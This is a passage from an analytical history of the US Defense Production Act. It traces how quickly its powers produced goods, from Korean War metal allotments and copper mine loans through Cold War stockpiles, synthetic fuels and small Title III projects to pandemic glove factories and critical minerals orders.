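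Materials were also a bigger problem for gloves than for N95 masks. Mask makers ran short of filter fabric, but American firms already made it and could expand. Three of them won awards to do so between May and July 2020. The United States had no production of nitrile rubber, so making a glove entirely in the country required a new chemical plant as well as a new glove factory. Regulatory approval mattered for ApiJect, but most of the glove projects stopped for other reasons, since they had no gloves to submit.

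The loss of buyers probably did the most damage, and it hurt even companies that had delivered. In September 2020, Glas, a former Commerce Department official, told NPR that supply chains would return to China within a year without tax incentives or a federal plan, according to Michigan Public. By the following spring, some Chinese protective gear sold for a tenth of what American factories charged, and at least three American companies had recently stopped making masks and gowns, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Glut of Chinese masks undercuts US companies*.

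The collapse deepened after mask mandates ended. About 70% of the 100 or so American mask companies that opened during the pandemic have closed, according to Midland Paper's news summary *The U.S. Invested Millions to Produce Masks at Home. Now Nobody's Buying*. American output of N95 and surgical masks fell by more than 90% between 2021 and 2023. If N95 output fell by the same proportion, it was below 30 million a month in 2023, less than in March 2020.

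China supplied about 5% of the nitrile gloves that Americans bought in early 2020 and 42.5% by the end of 2023, according to Vance's letter. US glove factories were still under construction as China's share grew. In Lincoln Daily News' *US tariffs on Chinese medical imports face industry doubt as alternative*, an American manufacturer complained that foreign competitors were selling for a penny what cost 5 to 10 cents to make in the United States. Building the factories faster would not have closed a gap that large, although a factory that opened in 2020 could have sold gloves while prices were high.

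Two experts who spoke to The Banner disagreed about the remedy. Greg LeRoy, who runs a group that monitors government subsidies, argued that Washington should have created steady demand by strictly enforcing rules that make federal agencies buy American gloves. Tinglong Dai, a business professor at Johns Hopkins, thought American companies could match foreign prices only by exporting on a large scale. Federal purchases would have helped, but the government waived its buy-American rules for 5.55 billion foreign gloves because American factories could not supply them. Even if agencies had bought all of those gloves from American factories in a single year, they would have used less than a third of the 18 billion a year that the projects were supposed to add.

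A purchase commitment under Title III could have guaranteed some sales, but the pandemic awards mostly paid for equipment and buildings. That was enough for an N95 maker in April 2020, because it could easily find buyers. But a glove company that won its award in mid-2021 needed customers in 2024 who would pay several times the price of imported gloves.

Shutting the factories also left less capacity for the next shortage. In April 2025, after new American tariffs and Chinese retaliation disrupted trade, demand for American-made protective equipment grew again. The few companies still making it were struggling to keep up, according to *PPE makers struggle with demand amid Chinese tariffs* in Becker's Hospital Review.

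## Building new industry in the Korean War

During the Korean War, the government promised to buy metal and machine tools from some industries before firms had built the capacity to make them. Most of the pandemic glove companies needed a similar commitment, because they would not make their goods for another three years. The government also lent money for mines and rationed steel, copper and aluminum. Monthly output of military aircraft rose almost fivefold in two and a half years, and steelmakers added a fifth to their capacity in less than four. But one big government-financed copper mine did not pour its first metal until two and a half years after the fighting ended.

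According to *Industrial Mobilization* (Vawter, 1983), a history written at a Pentagon college, supplying the Korean War was only a small part of the mobilization program. The larger aim was to be ready for a possible war with the Soviet Union by 1953, a date that soon slipped to 1954. Defense Secretary George Marshall chose a gradual three-year buildup costing about $130 billion, according to Time's *Mobilization*, although Congress had let the administration move as fast as it liked. Some of the delays described below therefore reflect a decision to go slowly.

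### The agencies

Truman at first planned to run mobilization through the existing departments. After China entered the war, he declared a national emergency on December 16, 1950, 99 days after the Act became law, and created the Office of Defense Mobilization to direct the whole effort from the White House. Its head, Charles E. Wilson, had been president of General Electric.

Two other agencies handled most of the work on production. The Defense Production Administration, which opened in January 1951, decided how much of each scarce material each program should get. The National Production Authority, part of the Commerce Department, wrote the orders that companies had to follow. On August 28, 1951, almost a year after the Act became law, Truman created a third agency, the Defense Materials Procurement Agency, in *Executive Order 10281* (1951). It took over buying metals and promising to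 buy them under Title III.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The National Production Authority first tried to free up metal with priority ratings and across-the-board cuts. Time reported that the agency ordered civilian manufacturers to use 15% less copper in January and February 1951 and 20% less in March, and that carmakers expected to build 10% fewer cars because they had no practical substitute for copper in radiators. *Red gold* (Dorn, 2024), a study of copper in the Korean War, concludes that these controls quickly proved inadequate and all but forced officials to adopt a stricter system.

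Ratings failed because too many orders had them, and they later failed the makers of N95 masks for the same reason. Suppose mills will produce 200,000 tons of aluminum in a quarter, and military contractors, worried about shortages, place rated orders for 250,000 tons. Orders for 50,000 tons must wait despite their priority, and civilian buyers get nothing. If officials instead allot 90,000 tons to military work and 110,000 to everyone else, the mills can fill every order that carries an allotment.

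The United States had used such a system in the Second World War. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon and alloy steel, copper and aluminum. Officials revived it on July 1, 1951, 296 days after the Defense Production Act became law. It worked in quarterly rounds:

1. Federal agencies estimated how much steel, copper and aluminum their programs would need. The Defense Department did this for weapons, and other agencies did it for uses such as power plants.
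2. The Defense Production Administration compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each program a share.
3. Each agency divided its share among its contractors.
4. A contractor passed part of its allotment to suppliers of "Class A" products, typically parts made to order. Makers of "Class B" products, mostly standard goods such as electric motors, got allotments directly from the government.
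5. Each manufacturer used its allotment to order metal from a mill.

*Washington Orders* (1952), a guide in the trade magazine *Plating*, explains that a Class B manufacturer needed permission to use copper from its own inventory on top of its quarterly allotment. If a shipment arrived late, the buyer could count it against the quarter in which it was due. Small users had a simpler procedure because the paperwork would have cost more than the metal was worth. Research laboratories, for example, could obtain up to 500 pounds of aluminum by certifying their own need, according to *NPA Priority Aid for Labs* in *Physics Today*. They had previously relied on emergency help from the National Production Authority, which was slow enough to delay many projects.

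The wartime plan had lapsed, so officials had no information on available critical materials when the Korean War began, according to the US Army Heritage and Education Center's *U.S. Readiness*. That partly explains why the new plan took so long to set up. Officials can rate a single order without this information, but they need it before they can start an allotment system.

At first, the plan left civilian manufacturers to compete for whatever metal remained. For the first quarter of 1952, officials planned to hold consumer-goods makers to about half of their peak 1950 output, down from 58%, Time reported. The metal shortage eased that spring, and officials began planning to relax the controls. In 1965, Commerce Secretary John Connor told Congress that the plan had been the "basic regulator" of wartime production until the government modified it in 1953.

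The plan quickly directed metal to military work and new factories, but it did not increase metal production. Mobilization officials also diverted some metal from the national stockpile to factories. In a 1952 summary published by the State Department, the Office of Defense Mobilization reported that consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, was only slightly lower in 1951 than in 1950, although builders started fewer homes and factories made fewer cars.

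### How fast the weapons came

Weapons deliveries rose within a year of the invasion but took about two and a half years to approach their peak. The table combines official and industry figures, which may not all cover the same goods.

| Period | Military equipment delivered per quarter | Military aircraft delivered per month |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1950 | $0.9 billion | 215 |
| April to June 1951 | About $3.75 billion | About 350 |
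| July to September 1951 | $5 billion | No figure |
| January to March 1952 | $5.4 billion at March's rate | No figure |
| July to September 1952 | Three-quarters of the target | More than 800 in July |
| October to December 1952 | No figure | About 1,000 in December |
| 1953 | $9 billion planned | About 1,000 |

The $0.9 billion figure comes from *Rearming by America* (1952), an article in the New Zealand newspaper the Press about a report by Henry Fowler, who by then ran the mobilization office. Time reported the $5 billion for the third quarter of 1951 and called it a one-third increase, which implies about $3.75 billion for the second quarter. The 1952 figure and the 1953 plan come from the State Department summary, which gives monthly rates of $1.8 billion and $3 billion for "hard goods".

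Fowler's report also shows that deliveries lagged far behind appropriations. Between June 1950 and October 1952, Congress voted $129 billion for military procurement and construction. About $41 billion of that, less than a third, had become finished goods or construction. Another $58 billion worth was being manufactured, and officials expected to place contracts for most of the rest over the next nine months.

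The Aircraft Industries Association's *Annual Report of the President* (1952) puts military aircraft output at about 215 planes a month in mid-1950 and roughly five times that in December 1952. Most of this growth came after the first year of war, in which monthly output rose by only about 60%. Output passed 800 planes a month in July 1952, according to Vawter. In *Report of the President*, written for the same association, Ramsey (1953) expected about 12,000 military planes for 1953. The program therefore took about 28 months from the passage of the Act to reach 1,000 planes a month. The armored-truck program of 2007 reached 1,000 trucks a month in seven months, but its product was simpler and needed little development.

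Tank production followed a similar path. *Forging the Sword* (Shiman and Webster, 1997), a history of government-owned arms factories, counts 1,742 tanks built in 1950, 2,232 in 1951 and 12,871 in 1953, the highest annual total of the Cold War. The Army accepted its first M47, a new medium tank, in June 1951, a year after the invasion, and eventually took 8,576, according to AFV Database's *90mm Gun Tank M47 Patton*. But much of the new production came too late for soldiers in Korea. Shiman and Webster find that when the fighting ended in July 1953, soldiers were in most cases still using Second World War types of tanks, guns and ammunition.

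Officials kept postponing the expected peak in spending. In the fall of 1951, Wilson moved it from July to October 1952, and a year later Fowler expected it around the middle of 1953. The Aircraft Industries Association admitted that its members were keeping to schedule mainly because officials had changed it. In late 1951, the government had postponed its goal of a 143-wing Air Force from 1954 to 1956.

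According to Time's *Armament*, a Pentagon production official named Boyer toured the aircraft and engine plants and found that the military's old schedules called for far more planes than the plants could build. Suppliers were making parts that no finished plane could use for months, which tied up scarce metal. A priority rating for those parts would only have added to the surplus. Boyer cut the goal for one bomber from 20 a month to 15, though the factory was building only 10.

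New designs caused further delay. Time's *Mobilization* reported that one factory had about 100 jet fighters waiting for replacement compressor pumps and that the B-47 bomber had faults in its fuel tanks and landing gear. Strikes had closed or disrupted 21 major defense plants, and the Air Force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, blamed them for setting the long-range program back a year. Officials could have delivered more weapons sooner by sticking to old models, but decided against it, reasoning that many of the weapons would soon be obsolete and that nobody knew when the Soviet Union might attack.

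### Machine tools and idle plants

Factories needed machine tools, the lathes, presses and other equipment that cut and shape metal, before they could make jet engines or tank parts. The machine tool industry had shrunk after 1945, when the government sold off its surplus tools and new orders fell to less than 15% of their wartime peak. In 1950 orders jumped to six times the previous year's level. *Machine-Tool Shortages*, a 1952 Senate report, found that even some of the country's largest manufacturers, including jet engine makers, could not get the tools they needed.

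The government used almost every power it had to relieve the machine-tool bottleneck. It banned most shipments of tools to buyers outside the defense industry until July 1952, and draft officials tried to avoid drafting machine-tool workers. It also ordered about 87,000 general-purpose tools, worth some $1.2 billion, and promised to take any that private buyers did not want, so toolmakers could start work without waiting for customers. By June 1958 they had sold all but 400 of these tools to industry, Vawter reports.

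That is the best result for a purchase commitment in the Act's history. The government risked being left with $1.2 billion in tools and ended up with less than half of one percent of them. It could make the promise fairly safely because the weapons program would create the demand. A similar promise to the glove makers could have left the government with billions of expensive gloves.

The Second World War had also left the government a large industrial reserve. On the eve of the Korean War it included 54 permanent installations and 400 other plants, of which 105 were idle. The ammunition plants had stood virtually abandoned for five years, so reopening them was slow, though it should have been faster than building new ones. Repairing and restarting 60 of them cost more than $600 million, and Shiman and Webster found that production took 18 months to two years to reach a satisfactory level.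 Workers had to take stored machine tools apart to clean off the heavy grease.

Reopening the idle plants may have saved little time. In 1951 the Army set up plants in Pennsylvania and California to make metal parts for ammunition, because the private firms that had made them in World War II were busy with civilian work. These plants took nearly two years to start production, about as long as it took to restore the old ammunition plants. An idle factory saves time only if it has been maintained, and the government had spent too little on maintenance in the late 1940s.

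### Steel, aluminum and titanium

By the start of 1952 the mobilization office had set goals for expanding basic industries. Officials wanted enough metal for both a large military program and a growing civilian economy, so that voters would not have to choose between the two. Vawter gives the targets, and the actual results in the table come from published industry and government statistics.

| Metal | Starting point | Target | When industry reached it |
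|---|---|---|---|
| Steel capacity | 100 million tons a year in 1950 | 120 million by 1954 | During 1953 |
| Aluminum capacity | 750,000 tons a year in 1950 | 1.5 million by mid-1954, later raised to 1.7 million | 1.5 million by 1955 at the latest |
| Titanium | About 500 tons produced in 1951 | An 800% increase by 1953 | Probably 1954 |

Steel met its goal, with capacity of about 124 million tons at the beginning of 1954. Aluminum came close, with smelters producing nearly 1.5 million tons in 1954 and more in 1955. Both industries were expanding a process they knew well, but the titanium industry was much newer. American producers made about 2,200 tons of titanium in 1953, between four and five times the 1951 figure, but needed more than 4,000 to match the planned increase. They passed that level in 1954.

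Nobody can say with much precision how much of this expansion would have happened anyway. The mobilization office reported in its summary that American industrial capacity had doubled between 1940 and early 1952 and that much of the growth in basic industries had come since 1945, so companies were already expanding before the war. The office thought optimism about future business was at least as important as military orders and government incentives. The incentives probably persuaded some companies to build sooner than they otherwise would have, perhaps by a year or two.

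### The copper mines

Title III is easier to assess through the copper mines, because each had a specific contract. The largest was San Manuel in Arizona. Magma Copper had bought the site in 1945 and sunk two shafts by 1948, but it was too small to finance a mine, mill, smelter and railroad. On July 10, 1952, 22 months after the Act became law, its subsidiary signed a contract to borrow up to $94 million at 5% interest from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, according to *San Manuel* (1957), a mining-industry account. Time's *Copper Strike for Magma* called it the biggest loan the agency had ever made to a private company. Magma first had to raise another $17 million privately, which it expected to do because the government had also offered a guaranteed market for the copper.

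The smelter poured its first copper on January 10, 1956, three and a half years after the contract. Time's *Mining* reported that this was six months ahead of schedule. The mine's planned output of 70,000 tons a year would raise American copper production by 8%. But the first copper came more than five years after the Act passed, and the war had been over since July 1953.

The federal loan probably still sped up the mine a great deal. Insurance companies had refused to lend the extra money that Magma might need, so without the loan the company would have had to find another lender or a bigger partner. It might have found one once copper prices rose, reaching about 46 cents a pound in early 1956. But it would then have been starting construction in 1956, when it was in fact pouring copper.

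The government divided the risk differently in two other projects. In Michigan, Copper Range got a federal loan for its White Pine deposit, which it expected to yield 35,000 tons a year. Its president, Morris LaCroix, had spent 13 months asking for the loan, according to Time's *Raw Materials*. In Nevada, Anaconda agreed to spend $33 million of its own money to open the Yerington mine. The Defense Materials Procurement Agency promised to buy any copper that Anaconda could not sell in the mine's first six years of production, at 25.5 cents a pound, one cent above the legal maximum at the time. Yerington was producing by 1953 and White Pine by 1955.

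Anaconda could begin sooner partly because it already had money and needed only protection against falling prices. A purchase commitment to such a company costs the government nothing unless prices fall. Magma needed cash as well as price protection, and it needed help for much longer, because it had to dig a deep underground mine before it could sell anything.

### Which law carried the money

Other laws funded much of the industrial expansion credited to the Act. Military appropriations were by far the largest source of money, and they gave manufacturers a reason to expand. Of the measures meant specifically to get plants built, a tax break was much larger than the Act's Title III.

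| Measure | Amount | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Military procurement and construction, June 1950 to October 1952 | $129 billion | Appropriations |
| Investment approved for fast tax write-offs, 1950 to 1958 | $23.1 billion | Revenue Act of 1950 |
| Private loans guaranteed, to January 1953 | More than $2.1 billion | Title III |
| Machine tools that the government promised to buy | $1.2 billion | Title III |
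| Direct federal loans, to January 1953 | More than $300 million | Title III |

The tax break let a company deduct the cost of an approved plant from its taxable income over five years, when the normal period could be 20 years or more. It came from section 124A of the tax code, which Congress added on September 23, 1950, 15 days after the Defense Production Act became law. Mobilization officials administered it alongside their powers under the Act, and their 1952 summary attributed it to the wrong law.

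A company that built a $10 million plant with a 20-year life and paid tax at 50% would normally deduct $500,000 a year. With the fast write-off, it would deduct $2 million a year for five years, cutting its annual tax bill by an extra $750,000. It would then have nothing left to deduct, so it would pay $250,000 a year more than it otherwise would for the remaining 15 years. If tax rates stayed the same, the total tax would be the same, but the company would have had the use of up to $3.75 million without interest. If rates fell before the higher tax bills began, as many companies expected in the early 1950s, it would also pay less overall.

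The $23.1 billion in the table is therefore private investment, and the cost to the Treasury was much smaller. The figure also covers more years than the loan figures do. Still, officials had approved $6.3 billion by August 1951, more than the three Title III measures combined. So many companies applied that the government stopped ruling on applications for 60 days late that year. From 1952 it checked them against 229 expansion goals, because a tax break open to everyone was a poor way to get the right mix of plants.

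Private firms also paid for much of the weapons industry's expansion. During the Second World War, aircraft companies had paid less than 14% of the cost of emergency factory buildings. Shiman and Webster found that in the Korean War the companies paid for almost three-quarters of about $1.1 billion in construction, helped by the same kind of tax break and by the government's offer to supply the machine tools.

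Title III mattered most for projects too risky for a tax break to be enough. A write-off is worth little to a company that cannot borrow the money to build, or that may never make a profit to deduct the cost from. A profitable steelmaker could use one immediately, but Magma needed the loan. The Controlled Materials Plan, a Title I power, helped both kinds of project get steel and copper for construction, but did not pay for any of it.

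### The steel seizure

The government reached the limit of its control over steel in the spring of 1952. The steelworkers' union wanted a raise, and the federal Wage Stabilization Board recommended one. The companies said they could afford it only if the government let them charge more for steel. Under the price-control rules, an industry could usually raise prices only if its profits, as a share of net worth, had fallen below 85% of the average for its three best years from 1946 to 1949. Steel profits were higher than that, so officials refused the price increase.

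On April 8, hours before a planned strike, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Managers stayed in place, but they now ran the mills for the government. Truman argued that a shutdown would endanger the troops and that a president had inherent power to prevent it. He did not use the Defense Production Act. Title II, then still in force, had a procedure for taking property, but the government's lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. He also declined to use the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which would have let him seek a court order delaying the strike for 80 days.

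The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize the mills and had it from neither. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

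Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later cases. Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. He put the seizure in the weakest group because Congress had provided other ways to handle such a strike. Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued in dissent that the war and the many defense programs Congress had passed gave the president a duty to keep steel flowing until Congress could act.

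The workers walked out after the ruling and stayed out for 53 days, until late July. If every mill had closed, the country would have lost about 14.5 million tons of steel at its 1950 capacity, roughly what the planned 20 million tons of new annual capacity would produce in nine months. Some mills kept working, so the actual loss was smaller. The government could decide who got the remaining steel through the Controlled Materials Plan, but the Act gave it no power to make the steelworkers go back to work.

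The decision did not affect rated orders, allotments or Title III contracts, because Congress had authorized them. A president who compels a company to fill a rated order is therefore still acting with Congress's approval, which Jackson considered the strongest basis for presidential power. Seizing a factory today would probably be harder to defend than Truman's seizure was, because Congress let the seizure powers in Title II expire in 1953.

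## Cold War stockpiles and later small-scale projects

The government ended up with only 400 machine tools from its Korean War promise to buy them, but similar promises to buy metal left it with almost $1.4 billion worth, most of which it had no plan to use. Stored metal can reach a factory much sooner than metal from a new mine, and the government's stocks eased several shortages, but only when they held the right material in a usable form. The government funded little new capacity under the Act after 1958. Congress revived the Act for synthetic fuel in 1980, and from 1985 the Pentagon used it for small projects in specialized materials. One of these projects took about six years to produce a finished plant.

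### Separate stocks under separate laws

The national stockpile is older than the Defense Production Act. Congress authorized $100 million for it in 1939, but the government had acquired only $54 million worth of materials before the United States entered the Second World War, according to the National Research Council's *Stockpile History* (2008). The Strategic and Critical Materials Stock Piling Act of 1946 made the program permanent. Officials estimated what the country would need in a long war, subtracted what it could produce or safely import, and bought the difference.

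The DPA inventory had no such target and held whatever the government had to buy under its Title III contracts. A supplemental stockpile held materials that the government got from abroad in exchange for surplus crops. The costs in the table come from the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Production Act Progress Report—No. 45* (1965), the record of a hearing that October.

| Stock | How the government acquired it | Cost | Who could approve a sale |
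|---|---|---|---|
| National stockpile | Purchases to meet wartime goals | $5.3 billion | Congress, though the president could release material for defense |
| Supplemental stockpile | Barter for surplus crops | $1.4 billion | Congress |
| DPA inventory | Title III purchases and purchase commitments | $1.4 billion | The president |

### How a price guarantee filled the warehouses

Suppose the government promises to buy up to 10,000 tons of a metal from a company at 25 cents a pound. If the market price is 30 cents, the company sells to private customers and the promise costs the government nothing. If the price falls to 20 cents, the company sells all 10,000 tons to the government, which pays $5 million for metal worth $4 million. The government must then store the metal and pay interest on the money it borrowed to buy it. At 4%, the interest is $200,000 a year, so after five years it equals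 the $1 million loss on the purchase.

Aluminum was the largest case. The government had encouraged smelters to expand by promising to buy metal they could not sell, and by 1965 the DPA inventory had 766,000 tons available for release, more than half of what American smelters had produced in 1954. Senator Willis Robertson, the committee's chairman, recalled getting the companies to stop bringing in Canadian aluminum and selling it to the government at the high guaranteed price. He put the saving at $90 million.

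Tungsten went from shortage to surplus in little more than a decade. Bell recounts that during the Korean War, officials had to withdraw tungsten from the national stockpile because there was too little for armor-piercing ammunition. By 1965, the government had 51 million pounds of tungsten ore in its DPA inventory to dispose of.

In June 1965, the whole DPA inventory was worth $902 million, down from the $1.38 billion it had cost. Only $42 million of it, less than 5%, counted toward the goals of the national stockpile. Officials told the committee that the Act's lending and purchase programs had lost about $900 million by then, including about $600 million in interest.

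These debts also limited what the Act could do in a new emergency. Title III then ran on a $2.1 billion line of credit from the Treasury, and the agencies that bought the metal owed almost all of it. Congress had wanted $100 million kept available for emergency purchases, but only about $20 million was uncommitted. With the Vietnam War growing, officials would have had to ask Congress for money before starting much new production.

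### Too much for which war?

President Kennedy said in January 1962 that he was "astonished" to find that the government had stockpiled $7.7 billion worth of materials, nearly $3.4 billion more than it expected to need in a war. The excess included $347 million worth of aluminum, according to Geopolitical Monitor. Kennedy stopped new purchases, made the figures public and supported a Senate investigation led by Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat.

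Part of the excess came from a change in the goals. Officials had planned for a five-year war until June 30, 1958, when they switched to a three-year war. This cut the combined goals from $8.5 billion to $4.4 billion and left the government with a surplus of 63 of its 75 materials. The $7.7 billion stockpile Kennedy cited would have fallen short of the old goals in total, though it would still have held too much of some materials and too little of others. Planning for a shorter war was reasonable once officials expected nuclear weapons to decide the outcome, but the government had already signed contracts with mines and smelters.

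The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry Into the Strategic and Critical Material Stockpiles of the U.S.* (1962) opened in March with the policies behind the stockpiles. By November the committee was examining nickel and tungsten contracts and the management of titanium. Witnesses and senators alleged excessive profits and political favoritism. M.A. Hanna, a mining firm whose chairman, George Humphrey, had been President Eisenhower's Treasury secretary, was one company that drew attention.

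Time reported that after three months of hearings, Symington announced that taxpayers stood to lose more than $1 billion. The magazine treated the announcement as partisan, and it was awkward for Symington because he had run the stockpile program in 1950 and 1951. Officials had already been sending Congress estimates of the likely loss on DPA programs since 1951. The estimate first passed $1 billion in June 1954 and was $1.26 billion by June 1962. In 1965, Robertson was still irritated that Symington had presented the loss as a discovery.

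The inquiry had a stronger case when it questioned what the government had bought, because some of the ore would have been useless under any war plan. Some of the government's manganese ore, in Montana, was only 25% manganese, while the stockpile required 46% to 48%. William Lawrence, the official in charge of stockpile planning, told the 1965 hearing that the government "might just as well leave it there." Robertson called the purchases a subsidy to the producers.

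### Four decades of selling

The government sold the surplus slowly because mining companies and foreign governments feared that sales would push prices down. In early 1962, Time reported that Congress had rejected almost every request to sell from the stocks it controlled. Sales picked up after a new committee began planning them in 1963. They rose from $167 million in fiscal 1964 to $424 million in fiscal 1965, helped by rising metal prices. The government reported a profit of more than $50 million on the 1965 sales, although the materials it still held were worth less than they had cost.

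The stockpile goals kept changing. In 1989 the Pentagon told Congress that the stockpile was about $12.5 billion short of what the country needed. By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the Pentagon put the entire requirement at $3.3 billion. Congress approved the sale of large quantities of 44 materials and moved what remained of the DPA inventory into the national stockpile.

Between fiscal 1993 and 2005 the government sold $5.9 billion worth of stockpiled materials. Of that, $1.65 billion went to the operating accounts of the armed forces, $92 million to Medicare trust funds, and $6 million to the World War II Memorial, according to the National Research Council. By 2003 the official stockpile requirement was close to zero.

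The stockpile's value fell from $9.6 billion in 1989 to $912 million in March 2023, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Revitalizing the National Defense Stockpile for an Era of Great-Power Competition*. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Access to Strategic and Critical Materials* found that the remaining stock would cover less than half of the military shortfalls expected in a national emergency such as a war with China. By 2023 the sales of the 1990s looked like a mistake, as the purchases of the 1950s had in 1962.

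### What a stockpile does to the lag

With a stockpile, most of the waiting happens in the years before the emergency. The material has already been mined, so a buyer waits only for permission, transport and any further processing. That can take weeks if the material is ready to use, whereas the San Manuel mine produced its first copper three and a half years after its loan contract.

Getting permission was often the slow part of releasing stockpiled materials. The 1946 law required six months' notice and the consent of Congress for an ordinary sale from the national stockpile. When a worldwide shortage of cadmium forced factories to cut production in the early 1960s, Congress waived the waiting period so the government could sell 2 million pounds immediately. The president could release metal from the DPA inventory without asking Congress, and in 1964 President Johnson approved a release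 of copper from it to help struggling manufacturers. U.S. law now lets an under secretary of defense order a release for defense production if the president has delegated that power.

Stocks helped most when a shortage was sudden and the material needed little further processing. In February 1966 the president released quinine from the national stockpile because soldiers in Vietnam were catching a strain of malaria that resisted the usual synthetic drug. In 1969, strikes at the world's two largest nickel producers began to affect American weapons makers, and the government released nickel that December.

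Ore is less useful than metal in an emergency because it has to be smelted first. By the early 1980s American furnaces were closing, and the government held large stocks of chromite and manganese ore that steelmakers could not use directly. The government paid to have 1.4 million tons of chromite and 1 million tons of manganese ore made into alloys. The work took from 1984 to 1994, longer than any war the stockpile was planned for.

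Even a supply of finished metal does not help if the bottleneck is later in production. In 1965 the military urgently needed aluminum landing mats for Vietnam, the panels that make a runway on soft ground. The government had plenty of surplus aluminum, but rated orders, some for aircraft, already filled the schedules of the large presses that shaped the mats. The Pentagon redesigned the mat for smaller presses, and the Army bought steel mats.

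The government also prepared for emergencies without storing tools, by signing standby contracts known as trigger orders. By August 1965 it had trigger orders with toolmakers for 12,551 machine tools worth $233 million. In an emergency, the toolmakers could start work as soon as officials told them to, and the government would again buy only the tools that private firms did not want. Trigger orders cost little to keep and could cut the award lag almost to nothing. But they could not shorten the time it took to build a tool, and they depended on the toolmakers still being in business.

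### Synthetic fuels

The Energy Security Act became law on June 30, 1980, soon after Iran's revolution helped to double the price of oil. It amended the Defense Production Act to let the government support synthetic fuel, meaning oil or gas made from coal, oil shale and similar materials. It also created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to finance private plants, and set a national goal of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992.

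Two large shale projects in Colorado won support under the amended Act in the summer of 1981, an exception to the long gap in Title III use that Levin describes. The government guaranteed Union Oil a price of $42.50 a barrel, adjusted for inflation, for about 10,000 barrels a day from a plant at Parachute Creek. It also guaranteed a loan of about $1.1 billion for Tosco's share of the nearby Colony project. Exxon, Colony's majority owner, abandoned the project in May 1982 because of rising costs, before it had produced any oil.

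Union finished its plant in 1983 but could not get the equipment that heated the shale to work reliably. It shipped its first oil in December 1986, a first-delivery lag of about five and a half years. The plant had produced roughly 4.5 million barrels by the time Union closed it in 1991, equal to nine days of production at the rate set by the national goal for 1987.

Union was trying to run a new process on a scale that nobody had managed before. Weak demand cannot explain the delay, because the company had a buyer and a guaranteed price above the market. The guarantee at least protected taxpayers, since it paid only for oil that Union delivered.

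Lower oil prices removed the political reason for the rest of the program. Crude fell below $15 a barrel in 1986, and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation closed that year after supporting only a handful of projects. The longest-lasting plant of the period, which turns coal into gas at Beulah, North Dakota, started production in 1984 with a federal loan guarantee under a different law. Its original owners defaulted in 1985, but it kept running for decades under new ones.

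### Small projects after 1985

The Pentagon revived Title III in 1985 for the narrower purpose of creating or keeping American sources of materials that weapons makers needed in small amounts. In 1994 GAO reviewed six of these projects. Five had produced material that met the program's own standards, but nine years after the revival none of the materials was in a weapon.

Even after a material meets the standard, engineers need "design-allowable" data, from repeated tests of how much stress, heat and wear it can take, before they can safely design a part around it. None of the six materials had completed those tests. A weapons program then has to choose the material, and after the Cold War the Pentagon was starting fewer programs and had less money to requalify parts in old ones. The first-delivery lag can be misleading for such projects, because a weapon that uses the material may still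 be years away when the first usable batch is delivered.

The project for gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that works well at high frequencies and is therefore useful in radar and satellite links, turned out better. In the mid-1990s Title III money went to several American companies that already made gallium arsenide wafers, the thin discs that manufacturers cut into chips, but were struggling against foreign competitors. The Pentagon wanted better and cheaper wafers, so the first delivery date matters less than when the companies could compete, which was about 2000, roughly five years later.

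The Pentagon considered the project a success because American producers had cut their prices and won a larger share of the world market. The producers were also lucky that sales of mobile phones, which used gallium arsenide chips, were growing rapidly. This gave them commercial customers, which the glove makers of 2021 never found.

The success did not extend to every product made from the material. In September 2026, Semiconductor Today's *5N+ awarded US$7.3m to establish US production of GaAs components* reported that the United States had no qualified source of gallium arsenide electro-optical components, which go into advanced sensors. The Pentagon had chosen a Canadian company, 5N Plus, to set up production, and announced the choice about a week after the company presented its proposal at a pitch competition. This suggests that the Pentagon can now make small awards quickly, though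 qualifying the components will probably take much longer.

These projects were small. The money Congress put into the Defense Production Act Fund in the 2010s works out at under $3 million a year for each project active in 2013. Projects of this size could keep a supplier in business or improve a process, but few could pay for a large factory. In a Hudson Institute memo, *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, Schadlow (2025) concludes that the Act has filled gaps in particular emergencies but has had "mixed results" in making lasting improvements to the defense industry.

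The beryllium plant at Elmore, Ohio, was one of the larger exceptions. Beryllium is a light, stiff metal used in nuclear weapons, satellites and the sensors of military aircraft. The only American plant that produced the pure metal from ore closed in 2000. In late 2005 its owner, Brush Wellman, won a first Title III contract to design a replacement. The project eventually cost about $90 million, most of it federal money.

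The company, by then called Materion, finished the plant in 2011, about six years after the first contract. Startup problems delayed steady output until at least 2012. In the meantime, the company and its military customers relied partly on imports and partly on beryllium ingots that the government had put in the national stockpile during the Cold War. The company had made beryllium for decades and already owned the site, but the metal's dust can cause a fatal lung disease, so the new plant needed unusually strict controls.

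## Critical minerals orders since 2022

The government has waited even longer for rare earths than it did for the beryllium plant. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong permanent magnets in missiles, aircraft and electric cars. On July 22, 2019, President Trump signed five determinations meant to rebuild American production of rare earths and magnets. More than seven years later, the only company mining rare earths in the United States was still preparing to ship its first finished magnets. Orders in 2022 and 2025 extended the Act's support to many other minerals, but most of the awards that followed paid for studies and early work.

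### What the orders changed

The 2019 determinations covered the whole supply chain, "from mines to magnets" (Mining News North, 2019). One was for separating heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. That determination, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2019), contains little more than the three findings that section 303 requires. It set no budget, production target or deadline, and named no company.

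On March 31, 2022, President Biden made the same findings for the minerals in large batteries, such as lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and manganese. He also waived the usual limits on section 303, including the need for an act of Congress above $50 million (*Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, Federal Register, 2022). The Pentagon later made at least five awards for these minerals, worth about $183 million in total, which would probably have required an act of Congress without the waiver.

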